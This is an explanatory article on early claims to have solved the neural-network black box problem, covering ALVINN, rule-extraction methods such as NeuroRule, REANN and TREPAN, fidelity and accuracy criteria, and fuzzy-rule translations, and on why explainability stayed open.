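# Early claims to have solved the black box problem in neural networks, and why explainability stayed an open problem

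## What the black box problem is

The black box problem is the difficulty of explaining, in terms a person can follow, why a trained neural network gives the outputs it does, even when that person can read every number inside it. A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, into an output, such as a steering direction, through many multiplications and additions. The numbers in that calculation are not chosen by a programmer but adjusted by an automatic procedure, called training, over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. The resulting network often works well without its makers being able to say how. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks*, an early survey by Baron, states the complaint in the form it has kept ever since, that networks look like black boxes and nobody can explain their decisions.

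### A network small enough to follow

The usual toy example is exclusive-or. There are two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Between the inputs and the output sit two hidden units, elements that each compute a weighted sum and pass it through a fixed function. The simplest such function is a threshold: the unit gives 1 if its sum is above zero and 0 if it is not. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂, the hidden units h₁ and h₂, and the output y. Three lines then describe a whole network:

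h₁ = 1 if 0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.4 > 0, otherwise 0

h₂ = 1 if 0.7x₁ + 0.6x₂ − 1.0 > 0, otherwise 0

y = 1 if 1.1h₁ − 1.5h₂ − 0.5 > 0, otherwise 0

The multipliers are the weights. The constant at the end of each sum sets how much input the unit needs before it switches on. There are nine of these numbers in all, and only four cases to work through.

| x₁, x₂ | Sum at h₁ | h₁ | Sum at h₂ | h₂ | Sum at y | y |
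|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 |

The hidden units are necessary. A single threshold unit would need a constant of zero or less, so that two 0s give 0. Each weight plus the constant would have to be greater than zero, so that either input alone gives 1. Both weights would then be positive, so adding them both to the constant would also give a total above zero, and two 1s would give 1 instead of 0.

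The last row shows that when both inputs are 1, the final sum is −0.9, which is below zero, so the network answers 0. This is a complete and correct account of the calculation, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason. To find a reason, someone has to read down the columns and notice that h₁ is on whenever at least one input is on, while h₂ is on only when both are. The network computes "at least one, but not both". That description isn't in the nine numbers, and a reader could supply it because there were so few cases to compare.

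The network would give the same four answers if its first hidden sum were 0.9x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.3, its second were −0.7x₁ + 1.0x₂ − 0.5, and its output sum were 1.2h₁ + 1.1h₂ − 0.6. But h₁ would then switch on only when the first input is on and the second is off, and h₂ only when the second is on and the first is off, so the network could fairly be described as "one without the other, whichever way round". Someone who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell which of the two networks they had.

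Thirty on-or-off inputs give more than a billion cases, too many to check by reading down the columns. Hidden units in larger networks also seldom have just one job each. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* likens neural networks to the brain, in that what they learn is stored across the strengths of many connections, whereas a conventional database keeps each item in a definite place.

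### Secret systems and systems nobody can follow

People also call a system a black box when its workings are kept secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) applies the term both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. A function can fit one meaning without fitting the other. A lender's secret scoring formula might be a sum of five terms that any applicant could check if the lender published it, whereas the exclusive-or networks above are fully public. The remedy for a proprietary system is disclosure, and the obstacles are commercial and legal.

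*How the machine thinks*, an article on spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, adds another kind of opacity, which comes from technical illiteracy. The code is available, but most people cannot read it. This too has a familiar remedy, which is to educate people or hire someone who can read the code. The article distinguishes both kinds from the opacity that arises from the nature of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. This last kind is the black box problem discussed here, and it remains even for an expert with full access to the system.

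### The driving network that followed the grass

One of the best early cases is ALVINN, a network that steered a robot vehicle from a camera picture. Pomerleau (1992) described it in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Pomerleau's *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, software shrank each picture to a grid of 30 by 32 points and passed the 960 values to four hidden units. These fed 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Waibel counts 3,994 weights, including constants, in the lecture slides *ALVINN*.

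Training took less than five minutes. While a person drove, the network received the same view of the road and produced its own steering direction. The training procedure, backpropagation, compared that direction with the driver's and changed the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

Pomerleau trained one such network on about two miles of a four-lane divided highway. It then drove for about four miles, sometimes swerving slightly towards or away from passing cars. At a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge, it swerved so hard that the safety driver had to take over. Tests on recorded pictures showed the same weakness. The network's steering error more than doubled when there was a guardrail at the left of the road.

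To find the cause, Pomerleau drew the weights running into each hidden unit as a picture, with light squares for positive weights and dark squares for negative. In all four pictures the upper corners stood out, while the centre and bottom had little influence. The grass of the central reservation appeared in the upper left corner. Grass had lined that side of the whole training stretch, and the size of the patch was an excellent guide to steering. The larger it looked, the further left the vehicle was and the more it needed to turn right. This guide was missing on the bridge, which had no grass.

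The network had done very well on its training examples, and Pomerleau doubted that more driving would have stopped it from relying on the grass. Because bridges are rare, a network can lower its total error by relying on grass everywhere, even if it fails badly at the few places without any. Adding random speckle to the training pictures, the standard remedy at the time, made the problem worse because it hid the thin lane markings and left the big patch of grass intact. Painting over or inserting whole patches worked. These changes were mostly near the upper corners and were made in three out of every four presentations of a training picture. The retrained network put little weight on the corners and relied mainly on the line at the left edge of the lane. It crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles without help, until the road changed width.

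Scientific American retold the episode in 2016 from Pomerleau's recollection. In that version, the vehicle was on city streets, and he discovered the role of the grass only after extensively testing how the software responded to different images. The thesis is more trustworthy on both points because it was written at the time, though it also describes such tests.

Critics often complained, Pomerleau wrote, that networks were of little use because nobody understood how or why they worked. He did not think an unexplained solution was useless, but he argued that understanding one can reveal where it is likely to fail, which matters a great deal when a network is steering a vehicle at highway speed. A central claim of his thesis is that networks are "not just black boxes" and that people can analyse and understand what they have learned.

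Pomerleau made a good case about ALVINN, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The network had only four hidden units, and because its inputs formed a picture, its weights did too. Pomerleau thought this made weight diagrams more useful for driving than for other tasks. Even so, one hidden unit that he interpreted as a detector for the left edge of the road had strong weights from the far right of the image, which he called puzzling. A diagram could also look normal when the network was faulty. He trained one network on a road without left turns and found it hard to see from the weights that anything was wrong, although the network would have steered badly on any bend to the left.

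He exposed that fault with a second technique, which he called sensitivity analysis. He showed the network roads at many positions and angles, recorded how active each hidden unit became, and multiplied this by the unit's weight to the correct steering output. The product measures how much the unit helps or hinders the correct output in each situation. In another network, two of the four hidden units seemed only to hinder it. When he repeated the calculation for an incorrect output, he found that these units helped by suppressing wrong steering directions. The technique needs input dimensions that an experimenter can vary smoothly, such as the position of a road, and he expected these to be harder to find in speech or handwriting.

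### Four criteria for an explanation

Other researchers wanted something more general than an engineer's reading of one network's weights. In *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed methods for turning networks into if-then rules and warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some form of explanation. According to Baron, researchers had turned to rules because earlier studies of networks' internal representations were each tied to one domain. According to *The truth is in there* (1997), rules had to supply two explanations that networks lack, one of how the network reached a particular decision and one of everything it has learned.

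The 1995 survey also set four criteria for judging the rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Nearly a decade later Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, still called this the prevailing framework and gave the usual measure for each. Fidelity is the share of test cases in which the rules give the same answer as the network, right or wrong. Accuracy is the share in which the rules give the true answer. If f_N(x) is the network's answer to case x, f_R(x) the rules' answer and h(x) the truth, then over a set of test cases

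fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

It is easy to confuse the fidelity of a set of rules, meaning how often they agree with the network, with their accuracy. Suppose a network sorts 100 loan applications into good and bad and gets 90 right, and the rules agree with it on 95, for a fidelity of 95%. The rules get 95 right if all five disagreements fall on applications the network got wrong, but only 85 if they all fall on ones it got right.

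Rules are consistent if those extracted after different training sessions on the same task classify the test cases in the same way, even though the sessions can end in different weights, as the two exclusive-or networks illustrate. (The word has since gained another meaning. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025), a set of rules is consistent if some network could obey all of them at once.) Comprehensibility is usually measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each one. It is the least rigorous of the four measures, because counting doesn't test whether a reader understands the rules. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019), which uses decision trees instead of lists of rules, relies on visual inspection rather than counting.

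The criteria can also conflict. Zhou pointed out that when a network makes an error, a rule that copies the error loses accuracy and a rule that corrects it loses fidelity, so no set of rules can score 100% on both unless the network is never wrong. Zhou concluded that the field had confused two goals. Someone who wants an accurate classifier that people can read should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand how a particular network works should ignore accuracy. The black box problem concerns the second goal, understanding the network. Several groups had reported that their rules outperformed the network they came from, but Zhou considered this undesirable for understanding the network, because the better rules don't show how it actually works.

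Rules can have perfect fidelity to a network without describing its inner workings. The exclusive-or function can be written as two rules: answer 1 if the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and answer 1 if the first is 0 and the second is 1. In every other case, the answer is 0. These rules satisfy every 1995 criterion because they agree with both exclusive-or networks in all four cases, are always right, come out the same whichever network one starts from, and are very short. Yet they closely match the inner workings of only one of the two networks, and none of the four measures captures this difference.

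Perfect scores are easy to get on a problem with four cases. For a network of any real size, the full list of weights has perfect fidelity but is unreadable, and a single rule of thumb that people can read will often misstate what the network does. Later claims to have solved the black box problem usually met only some of the four criteria.

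## The claim that a network can be turned into readable rules

One of the oldest claims to have solved the black box problem rests on rule extraction, which means deriving if-then rules or a decision tree from a trained network. Rule extraction appealed to researchers in the late 1980s because of expert systems, programs that diagnosed faults or illnesses by applying rules collected from human specialists. An expert system could justify a conclusion by listing the rules behind it, but collecting those rules was slow and expensive. A network could learn the same kind of task from examples. Researchers wanted a program that could learn from examples and still show the rules behind its conclusions.

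### An expert system with no rules in it

*Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* (Gallant, 1987) described an early attempt called MACIE. ("Connectionist" was a common word for neural networks at the time.) MACIE's knowledge base is a table of whole numbers, the weights of a network. A separate program uses the table to draw conclusions, choose what to ask the user next and justify its answers. Gallant found it amusing that the justifications took the form of if-then rules "even though there are no such rules in the knowledge base".

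A small example from his paper gives the flavour. There are three possible conclusions, G1, G2 and G3, and three yes-or-no inputs, each worth +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 while unknown. Every conclusion has a weighted sum, and the largest sum wins:

G1 = −1 + 2V₁ + 2V₂ + 5V₃

G2 = −2 + 2V₁ − V₂ − 5V₃

G3 = 1 + 3V₁ + 3V₂ − 4V₃

If the user has said only that V₂ is true, the sums for G1, G2 and G3 are 1, −3 and 4. G3 is ahead of G2 by 7, and the two missing inputs can change that gap by at most 2, because the weights of G2 and G3 differ by only 1 on each input. MACIE can therefore rule out G2. It next asks about V₃, and concludes G1 if V₃ is true and G3 if it is false.

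Across all eight combinations of inputs, the twelve numbers amount to three rules. The output is G1 if V₃ is true, G3 if V₃ is false and V₂ is true, and G2 if both are false. The rules make it obvious that V₁ never changes the winner, which is hard to see from the numbers because its weights are as large as many of the others. V₁ has no effect on the winner because it moves all three sums up or down by nearly the same amount.

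Gallant's main example was a network that diagnosed faults in an imaginary lemonade factory, using eight unreliable gauges to choose among nine possible verdicts. It scored about 810 points out of 1,000 on noisy test cases, compared with 513 for always giving the most common verdict. Gallant doubted that anyone could have written an equally good expert system by hand. But the network had no hidden units. Each verdict depended on a single weighted sum of the gauge readings, so there was nothing between input and output to interpret.

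In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu (1995) made the general claim that networks with hidden units can be turned into readable rules. They compared networks with decision trees, which are flow charts of simple tests, such as whether a salary is above 50,000, that end in an answer. They argued that people saw trees as readable and networks as black boxes because there had been no proper technique for reading a network. They presented an algorithm for extracting rules from networks and reported that these rules matched those from decision trees in accuracy, number and conditions per rule. If they were right, the black box problem came from the lack of a tool, not from a property of networks, and a good enough tool would solve it.

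### Reading the units or querying the whole network

Researchers have built tools for extracting rules from neural networks in two main ways. Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit separately and then combine them. Pedagogical methods feed inputs into the network and learn rules from its outputs, without looking inside it. A few methods mix the two.

In the exclusive-or network whose hidden units h₁ and h₂ stand for "at least one" and "both", a decompositional method looks for the smallest sets of inputs that switch each unit on. Either input alone switches on h₁, since 0.8 − 0.4 and 0.9 − 0.4 are both above zero, but h₂ needs both inputs. The output comes on when h₁ is on and h₂ is off. Putting the rules for the hidden units into the rule for the output gives "answer 1 if at least one input is on, but not both". On the other exclusive-or network, the same procedure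 gives "answer 1 if the first input is on without the second, or the second without the first". The two descriptions differ because the networks work differently inside. A pedagogical method would produce identical rules for both networks, because they give the same answers in all four cases it tries.

Decompositional methods are therefore more promising, but they also require more computation, because a unit with n on-or-off inputs has up to 2ⁿ combinations to search. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a systematic review, lists the shortcuts researchers have tried. Some limit the number of conditions in a rule or consider only combinations that occur in the data. Others treat every hidden unit as fully on or fully off, even if it can take any value in between. Many simplify the network itself, leaving fewer links to search.

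### NeuroRule and a rule known in advance

*NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995) describes a decompositional extraction in enough detail for a reader to check every step. A program generated 1,000 imaginary people with nine attributes, including age, salary, commission and make of car, and assigned each person to Group A or Group B by a fixed rule with a little random error. The rule placed people under 40 in Group A if they earned between 50,000 and 100,000, people from 40 to 59 if they earned between 75,000 and 125,000, and people of 60 or over if they earned between 25,000 and 75,000. It placed everyone else in Group B.

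Lu and colleagues divided the attributes into ranges, which gave 86 on-or-off inputs, and trained a network with four hidden units. A penalty on large weights shrank the unimportant weights towards zero during training. They then repeatedly removed the weakest links and retrained the network, as long as it still classified more than 90% of the training examples correctly. This left 17 of the more than 350 links, along with seven inputs and three hidden units.

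Each hidden unit could still produce any value between −1 and 1, so the network could not yet be written as a set of rules. Lu and colleagues sorted the values that occurred into clusters and replaced each value with its cluster's average. This left one hidden unit with two possible values and the other two with three each, making 18 combinations. They calculated the network's output for all 18 and found that five led to Group A. Three conditions on the hidden units described those five. They then worked out which inputs produced each hidden value and substituted them into the conditions. One of the resulting rules required a combination of age codes that no real person could have, so they dropped it. Four rules for Group A remained, plus a default of Group B.

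These rules put the same people in Group A as the rule that generated the data. C4.5rules, a standard program that learns rules from data without a network, needed 18 rules for the same task.

Three of the four rules mention commission, which played no part in the original rule. In the artificial data, people who earned 75,000 or more never received commission and everybody else did, so the network could use "no commission" as a substitute for "a salary of at least 75,000". If employers began to pay commission to high earners, the network would start to make mistakes. ALVINN's reliance on grass was a similar weakness, but Pomerleau had to study pictures of weights to find it. Here, anyone who can read the rules can spot the reliance on commission.

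NeuroRule did less well on a harder task from the same collection, in which group membership also depended on education. It produced five rules. On 10,000 new records, two were always right, but the other three were right in 78%, 89% and 92% of the cases they covered. Lu and colleagues attributed the mistakes to errors in the pruned network, which the rules reproduced.

Even the successful case is limited as evidence, because a short rule had generated the data. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a rule, but it provides little evidence about tasks for which no short rule exists. The extracted rules also describe only the pruned network. Lu and colleagues noted that the network was more accurate before they pruned it, so the full and pruned versions must have disagreed on some cases. Someone already using a large network would get an explanation of a smaller network that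 could replace it.

### REANN and the two-line cancer rule

Kamruzzaman and Islam (2010), in *Extraction of Symbolic Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*, used a similar method, REANN, and drew a much bigger conclusion from it. REANN starts with one hidden unit and adds more, one at a time, according to how well the network performs on the training examples. It then prunes unnecessary links and inputs.

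The program next clusters the values that each hidden unit produces. The unit's value for the first training example becomes the first cluster. Each later value joins the nearest cluster if that cluster is within a chosen distance, and otherwise starts a new one. The program then replaces the values in each cluster with their average and checks whether the network is still accurate enough. If it isn't, the program shortens the distance and clusters again. Kamruzzaman and Islam point out that a short enough distance will always preserve the accuracy, though the number of separate values may then become impractically large.

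A routine called REx writes the rules. Kamruzzaman (2010) presents it separately in *REx*. The routine takes an example and finds the shortest set of conditions that covers it while excluding examples from other classes. It then sets aside every example that meets those conditions and repeats this until none are left. Finally, it deletes redundant rules and chooses a default answer for cases that no rule covers.

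One of the test problems was breast cancer, with 699 cases and nine scores for each. REANN reduced it to two lines:

If clump thickness ≤ 0.6 and bare nuclei ≤ 0.5 and mitosis ≤ 0.3, then benign.

Otherwise, malignant.

This rule was right in 336 of the 349 test cases (96.28%) and in 93.43% of the 350 training cases. (The paper's text gives the same two figures for the network but reversed, with the higher one for training. The table of rule accuracies has them in the right order, because no whole number of correct answers out of 350 comes to 96.275%.) Kamruzzaman and Islam concluded that, with rules like these, neural networks "should no longer be regarded as black boxes". *REx* ends with the same sentence.

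The evidence for that sentence came from four small data sets. Apart from the breast cancer cases, they contained 768 people tested for diabetes, 150 iris flowers and 11 descriptions of the seasons. *REx* used 14 examples of whether to play golf in place of the diabetes data. Over ten runs, pruning left the breast cancer networks with an average of 6.8 nodes, including inputs and outputs, and 5.8 connections. The smallest network had one hidden unit, which received three of the nine scores. A network like that adds up three weighted numbers, and its output depends on the total. Most people could follow it without any rules, so it was hardly a black box by the time REANN reached the extraction step.

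There was also little reason to use a network for some of these problems. In the paper's comparison, the ordinary decision-tree programs C4.5 and CART scored 95.3% and 94.7% on breast cancer, only one or two points below REANN, and their trees can be read directly. The gap was wider for diabetes, where REANN scored 76.6% and the tree programs 70.9% and 72.4%. For irises, Kamruzzaman and Islam ranked REANN above an earlier rule-extraction method, 98.67% to 97.33%, but 98.67% was REANN's accuracy on its training examples. On the test examples, REANN also scored 97.33%.

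They did not report fidelity, which is how often the rules and the network give the same answer. For the smallest breast cancer network, the rules and the network had the same accuracy, which suggests that they agreed on nearly every case. But a claim to have explained a network requires measuring that agreement, because a good set of rules unrelated to the network could be just as accurate. The conclusion is fair for the tiny networks left after pruning, but it doesn't follow for networks that nobody can prune to six connections.

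### TREPAN and the network as an oracle

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoided both the pruning and the unit-by-unit search. Their program, TREPAN, treats the network as an oracle that will classify any case it is given, so extraction becomes an ordinary problem of learning the network's behaviour. TREPAN first replaces the true label of every training example with the class the network assigns, then builds a decision tree that predicts those classes.

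Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples because each test divides them into smaller groups, so the lowest tests may be based on only a handful. TREPAN generates more. For example, if a branch of the tree is for patients over 60 with high blood pressure, it makes up patients who fit that description, fills in their other details at random according to how common each value is in the training data, and runs them through the network. It uses at least 1,000 cases, real and invented, to choose each test. One weakness is that it draws each detail separately, so some invented patients may have combinations of features that no real patient has.

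The tests can combine several conditions. An m-of-n test passes if at least m of its n conditions hold. For example, "two of a, not-b and c" passes if a holds without b, a holds with c, or c holds without b. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries adding others to see whether they separate the network's answers better.

To decide where to extend the tree, TREPAN gives each unfinished branch the score

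reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch that receives 30% of cases and agrees on 80% of them scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. It comes before a branch that agrees on only half its cases but receives just 5% of them, with a score of 0.025. A branch stops growing when nearly all the cases that reach it almost certainly belong to one class. The whole tree stops at 15 tests, or internal nodes, a limit that Craven and Shavlik set to keep it readable. They acknowledged that describing a network with high fidelity may take a very large tree in some domains.

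They tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins) among 468 sequences, finding protein-coding regions in 20,000 pieces of DNA, and classifying 435 voting records from the US Congress. The networks had a single layer of at most 40 hidden units. The figures below are percentages for test cases.

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of C4.5 tree learned from the data | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
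|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter task. For heart disease the gain was almost eleven percentage points. The extracted trees were also small. On the protein-coding task, C4.5 needed 155 tests on average and TREPAN needed 10, although TREPAN's tests contained more conditions, 36 in total. Craven and Shavlik argued from such counts that their trees were as comprehensible as ordinary ones. They admitted that comprehensibility is "problematic to measure", and the counts may understate the complexity of m-of-n tests. A "three of five" test counts as five symbols, but writing it out in full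 takes ten separate alternatives.

The fidelity column matters most to someone who wants to know why the network gave its answer. A fidelity of 94.1% means that the tree and the network disagreed on about 18 of the 303 heart patients. If the only possible answers are disease and no disease, one of the two must be right each time they disagree. The accuracies then imply that the network was right for about 13 of these patients and the tree for about 5. A doctor can find such cases by running both, but will have no explanation for the network's answer, which is more likely to be right than the tree's.

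The tree and the network give the same answer for the other 285 patients, but possibly for different reasons, as with the exclusive-or rules. A tree might diagnose a patient from age and blood pressure when the network relied mainly on an exercise test.

The tree and the network agreed least on the promoter task, where they differed on about one sequence in seven. The tree classified promoters well but predicted the network's output rather poorly, matching the correct labels more often than it matched the network.

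TREPAN has the great advantage of working on any model that can be queried. Craven and Shavlik noted that it could extract trees from opaque classifiers other than neural networks. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), Craven applied it to groups of networks that work together, to a network that predicted exchange rates and to one that controlled lifts.

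### Why the field did not think itself finished

By the late 1990s researchers could turn a small network into a page of rules or a small tree that kept most of its accuracy, and sometimes the result outperformed any rules or tree they could learn directly from the data. Yet few people outside the field used these methods. In *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, Craven and Shavlik (1999), who had invented TREPAN, argued that after nearly a decade of active research the technology had made less impact than it should have. They thought that readable descriptions of complex models mattered more than ever, and that rule extraction could still succeed if researchers addressed several issues they commonly overlooked.

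Little had changed eleven years later. In *Quo Vadis?* (2010), Diederich, Tickle and Geva pointed to significant applications over two decades, but found that data-mining software generally did not include rule extraction and that a commercial breakthrough might still be some time away. The obstacles they named included a lack of evaluation techniques and of larger benchmark data sets. Diederich and Tickle had co-written the 1995 survey that set the four criteria for judging rules, so their complaint about evaluation suggests that those criteria had not settled how to evaluate them. REANN, with its 11 seasons and missing fidelity figures, is a fair example of both problems.

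Deep networks, which stack many layers of hidden units, became the dominant approach to image and speech recognition in the early 2010s, and nearly all the extraction methods dated from before then. In *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, Hailesilassie (2016) tabulated 14 algorithms and found only one, DeepRED, designed for deep networks. DeepRED uses decision trees to describe each layer in terms of the layer before it, then merges the results into rules that relate the network's inputs to its outputs. Hailesilassie concluded that the deep network "is still a black box system".

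El Mekkaoui and colleagues found 89 papers proposing 81 methods. The number of papers rose through the 1990s, then fell, and recovered only in recent years. As of 2023, most of the methods were for networks with no more than three hidden layers. DeepRED's running time could grow exponentially with the number of layers and the size of the training set, though researchers have since proposed faster versions. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also complain that researchers have done too little work on deleting redundant rules, although a large network can produce many of them.

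Decompositional methods probably face a more serious obstacle than running time. They assume that each hidden unit stands for something a rule can usefully mention, as h₁ stood for "at least one". El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that networks generally spread each concept over many units and use each unit in many concepts. A rule may therefore describe accurately when a single unit switches on without corresponding to anything a person would recognise. This counts against Setiono and Liu's diagnosis. The lack of a technique contributed to the problem in 1995, but so does the way networks store what they have learned.

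Whether a rule is readable also depends on the network's inputs. Every readable rule in these experiments used inputs that already mean something to people, such as age, salary, clump thickness and petal length. ALVINN's inputs were the brightness of 960 points. A rule with three conditions on individual points would be as short as REANN's cancer rule, but a driver would learn almost nothing from it. The review mentions one method that explains a network's decisions in terms of features the network has formed internally, but somebody still has to work out what those features are.

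For deep networks, El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend methods in the style of TREPAN, because these need no access to the network's internals and don't depend on the number of layers. A few such methods, only 3 of the 81 reviewed, explain single decisions instead of the whole network. LORE, for example, takes one decision, generates similar cases and fits a small decision tree to the network's answers to them. El Mekkaoui and colleagues warn that all these substitute models are approximations and may not explain the network's behaviour completely or accurately.

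## The claim that a network already is a set of rules

Rules extracted from a network agree with it most of the time. Other researchers wanted complete agreement, so they tried to prove that a network and a set of rules are the same function written in two ways. With such a proof, the network already is a set of rules, so there is nothing to extract. There is also no need to measure fidelity on test cases, because the two agree on every possible input.

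*Are artificial neural networks black boxes?* (Benítez, Castro and Requena, 1997) gave the best-known proof of this kind. It offered an interpretation after which networks would "no longer be seen as black boxes". Kamruzzaman and Islam made almost the same claim for REANN thirteen years later, but on much weaker grounds. Benítez and colleagues proved a theorem about networks with a single layer of hidden units. This restriction is mild because such networks are universal approximators, meaning that with enough hidden units they can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

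### Rules that are partly true

The rules in the theorem are fuzzy. In ordinary logic a statement is either true or false, but in fuzzy logic it is true to some degree between 0 and 1. "The room is warm" might be true to degree 0.2 at 18 °C and to degree 0.9 at 25 °C. A fuzzy rule such as "if the room is warm, run the fan at speed 4" takes effect in proportion to how true its condition is. In an additive system, the kind Benítez and colleagues used, a program multiplies the number in each rule by the degree to which the rule's condition holds, then adds up the results. At 18 °C this rule would contribute 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to the fan speed. Fuzzy rules are popular in control engineering, partly because an expert can write them in everyday words.

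A hidden unit looks like one of these rules. If its output always lies between 0 and 1, it can serve as the degree to which some condition holds. The next unit multiplies that output by a weight and adds the result to a total, just as an additive system does with the number in a rule. So a network with five hidden units amounts to five rules of the form "if this weighted sum is large, add that number". But each condition is still a weighted sum of all the inputs, which is what people could not interpret in the first place. Benítez and colleagues found a way to split up this sum.

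### From a weighted sum to a list of conditions

Their method relies on a property of the logistic function, a common choice for hidden units:

s(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This function rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z is 0. Dividing s(z) by 1 − s(z) gives eᶻ, which is the odds corresponding to the degree s(z). Since eᵃ⁺ᵇ is eᵃ times eᵇ, adding two numbers inside the function multiplies their odds. Turning the odds back into a degree gives

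s(a+b) = s(a)s(b) / [s(a)s(b) + (1 − s(a))(1 − s(b))]

For example, s(1) is 0.731 and s(2) is 0.881. Their product is 0.644, and the product of their complements, 0.269 and 0.119, is 0.032. Dividing 0.644 by the sum of the two products, 0.676, gives 0.953, which is s(3).

The right-hand side of the formula uses a and b only separately, so Benítez and colleagues could treat s(a) and s(b) as the degrees to which two conditions hold, and the formula as a new logical connective that joins them. They called it "i-or", for "interactive or". This works for any number of terms, so a weighted sum of nine inputs becomes nine conditions joined by i-or, and the constant in the sum can be treated as one more condition, which never changes.

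Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006), in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*, illustrated this connective with a car whose features are each rated from 0 (bad) to 1 (good). If "and" joins the ratings, one bad feature ruins the car's overall rating. If "or" joins them, one good feature is enough. With i-or, good ratings reinforce each other, as do bad ratings, and a mixture of the two partly cancels out. A rating of exactly 0.5 has no effect. Combining 0.731 with 0.119, for instance, gives 0.269, because these are s(1), s(−2) and s(−1), and 1 + (−2) = −1. This is a sensible way to rate a car, and it is equivalent to adding positive and negative numbers.

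Each condition has the form s(wx), where x is an input and w its weight. Benítez and colleagues put this into words as "x is greater than approximately 2.2/w", because s(2.2) is 0.9 and the condition is therefore true to degree 0.9 when x reaches 2.2/w. For a negative weight, they used "not greater than approximately" and replaced w with its absolute value.

The exclusive-or network whose hidden units stand for "at least one" and "both" can be translated in this way. It had threshold units, but if every number in the two hidden sums is multiplied by ten and the logistic function replaces the thresholds there, the network still gives the right answer in all four cases. It then becomes two rules:

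If x₁ is greater than approximately 0.275 i-or x₂ is greater than approximately 0.244 i-or c₁, then add 1.1.

If x₁ is greater than approximately 0.314 i-or x₂ is greater than approximately 0.367 i-or c₂, then subtract 1.5.

The answer is 1 if the total is above 0.5. The terms c₁ and c₂ come from the constants in the hidden sums, and their degrees of truth are fixed at 0.018 and 0.00005.

The translation is exact, but it hardly makes the network easier to understand. The two rules have very similar conditions, although one hidden unit needs only one input to be on and the other needs both. The difference lies mainly in c₁ and c₂, and a reader would have to do the arithmetic to find it. The original network and the translation each have nine numbers, and neither contains the description "at least one, but not both".

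### The iris rule

Benítez and colleagues also applied their method to the iris flower data set. Castro, Mantas and Benítez (2002) returned to the result in *Interpretation of artificial neural networks by means of fuzzy rules*. One of the conditions was that the sepal width is "not greater than approximately 137.500", but sepals in the data set are between 2 and 4.4 centimetres wide.

The strange number, 137.5, comes from the translation. The network's weight on sepal width was −0.016, and the translation divides 2.2 by the size of that weight, so a weight closer to zero produces a larger number in the rule.

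For a sepal 3 centimetres wide, the condition is true only to degree 0.488, slightly more false than true, although its wording suggests that it holds for every iris ever measured. This happens because every condition of the form s(wx) is half true when x is zero, whatever the words "greater than approximately" suggest. The condition hardly matters, since the weighted sum changes by only about 0.04 between the narrowest and the widest sepal. That is easy to see from a weight of −0.016 on an input of a few centimetres, so in this case the rule is harder to read than the network.

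The 2002 paper fixed this fault by fitting the fuzzy conditions to each input's actual range of values, which required a new connective. The resulting rules still matched the network exactly and no longer referred to unrealistically wide flowers. But such a repair can only move an input's weight to another part of the rule. Suppose the condition on sepal width is redrawn to go from almost false at 2 centimetres to almost true at 4.4. Sepal width would then look important, and the rules would stop matching the network unless the connective, or some other part of the rule, recorded that sepal width has almost no influence.

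The paper's breast cancer example consists of two rules with nine conditions each, plus a default. Castro and his co-authors left the final analysis of these rules to a specialist doctor. REANN's rule for breast cancer had only three conditions, though it described a heavily pruned network. A doctor might well be able to interpret nine conditions, but would have to combine them with i-or, an unfamiliar connective that lets every condition offset every other. A list joined by "and" is easier to check because people can stop at the first condition that fails, whereas with i-or they have to weigh the whole list.

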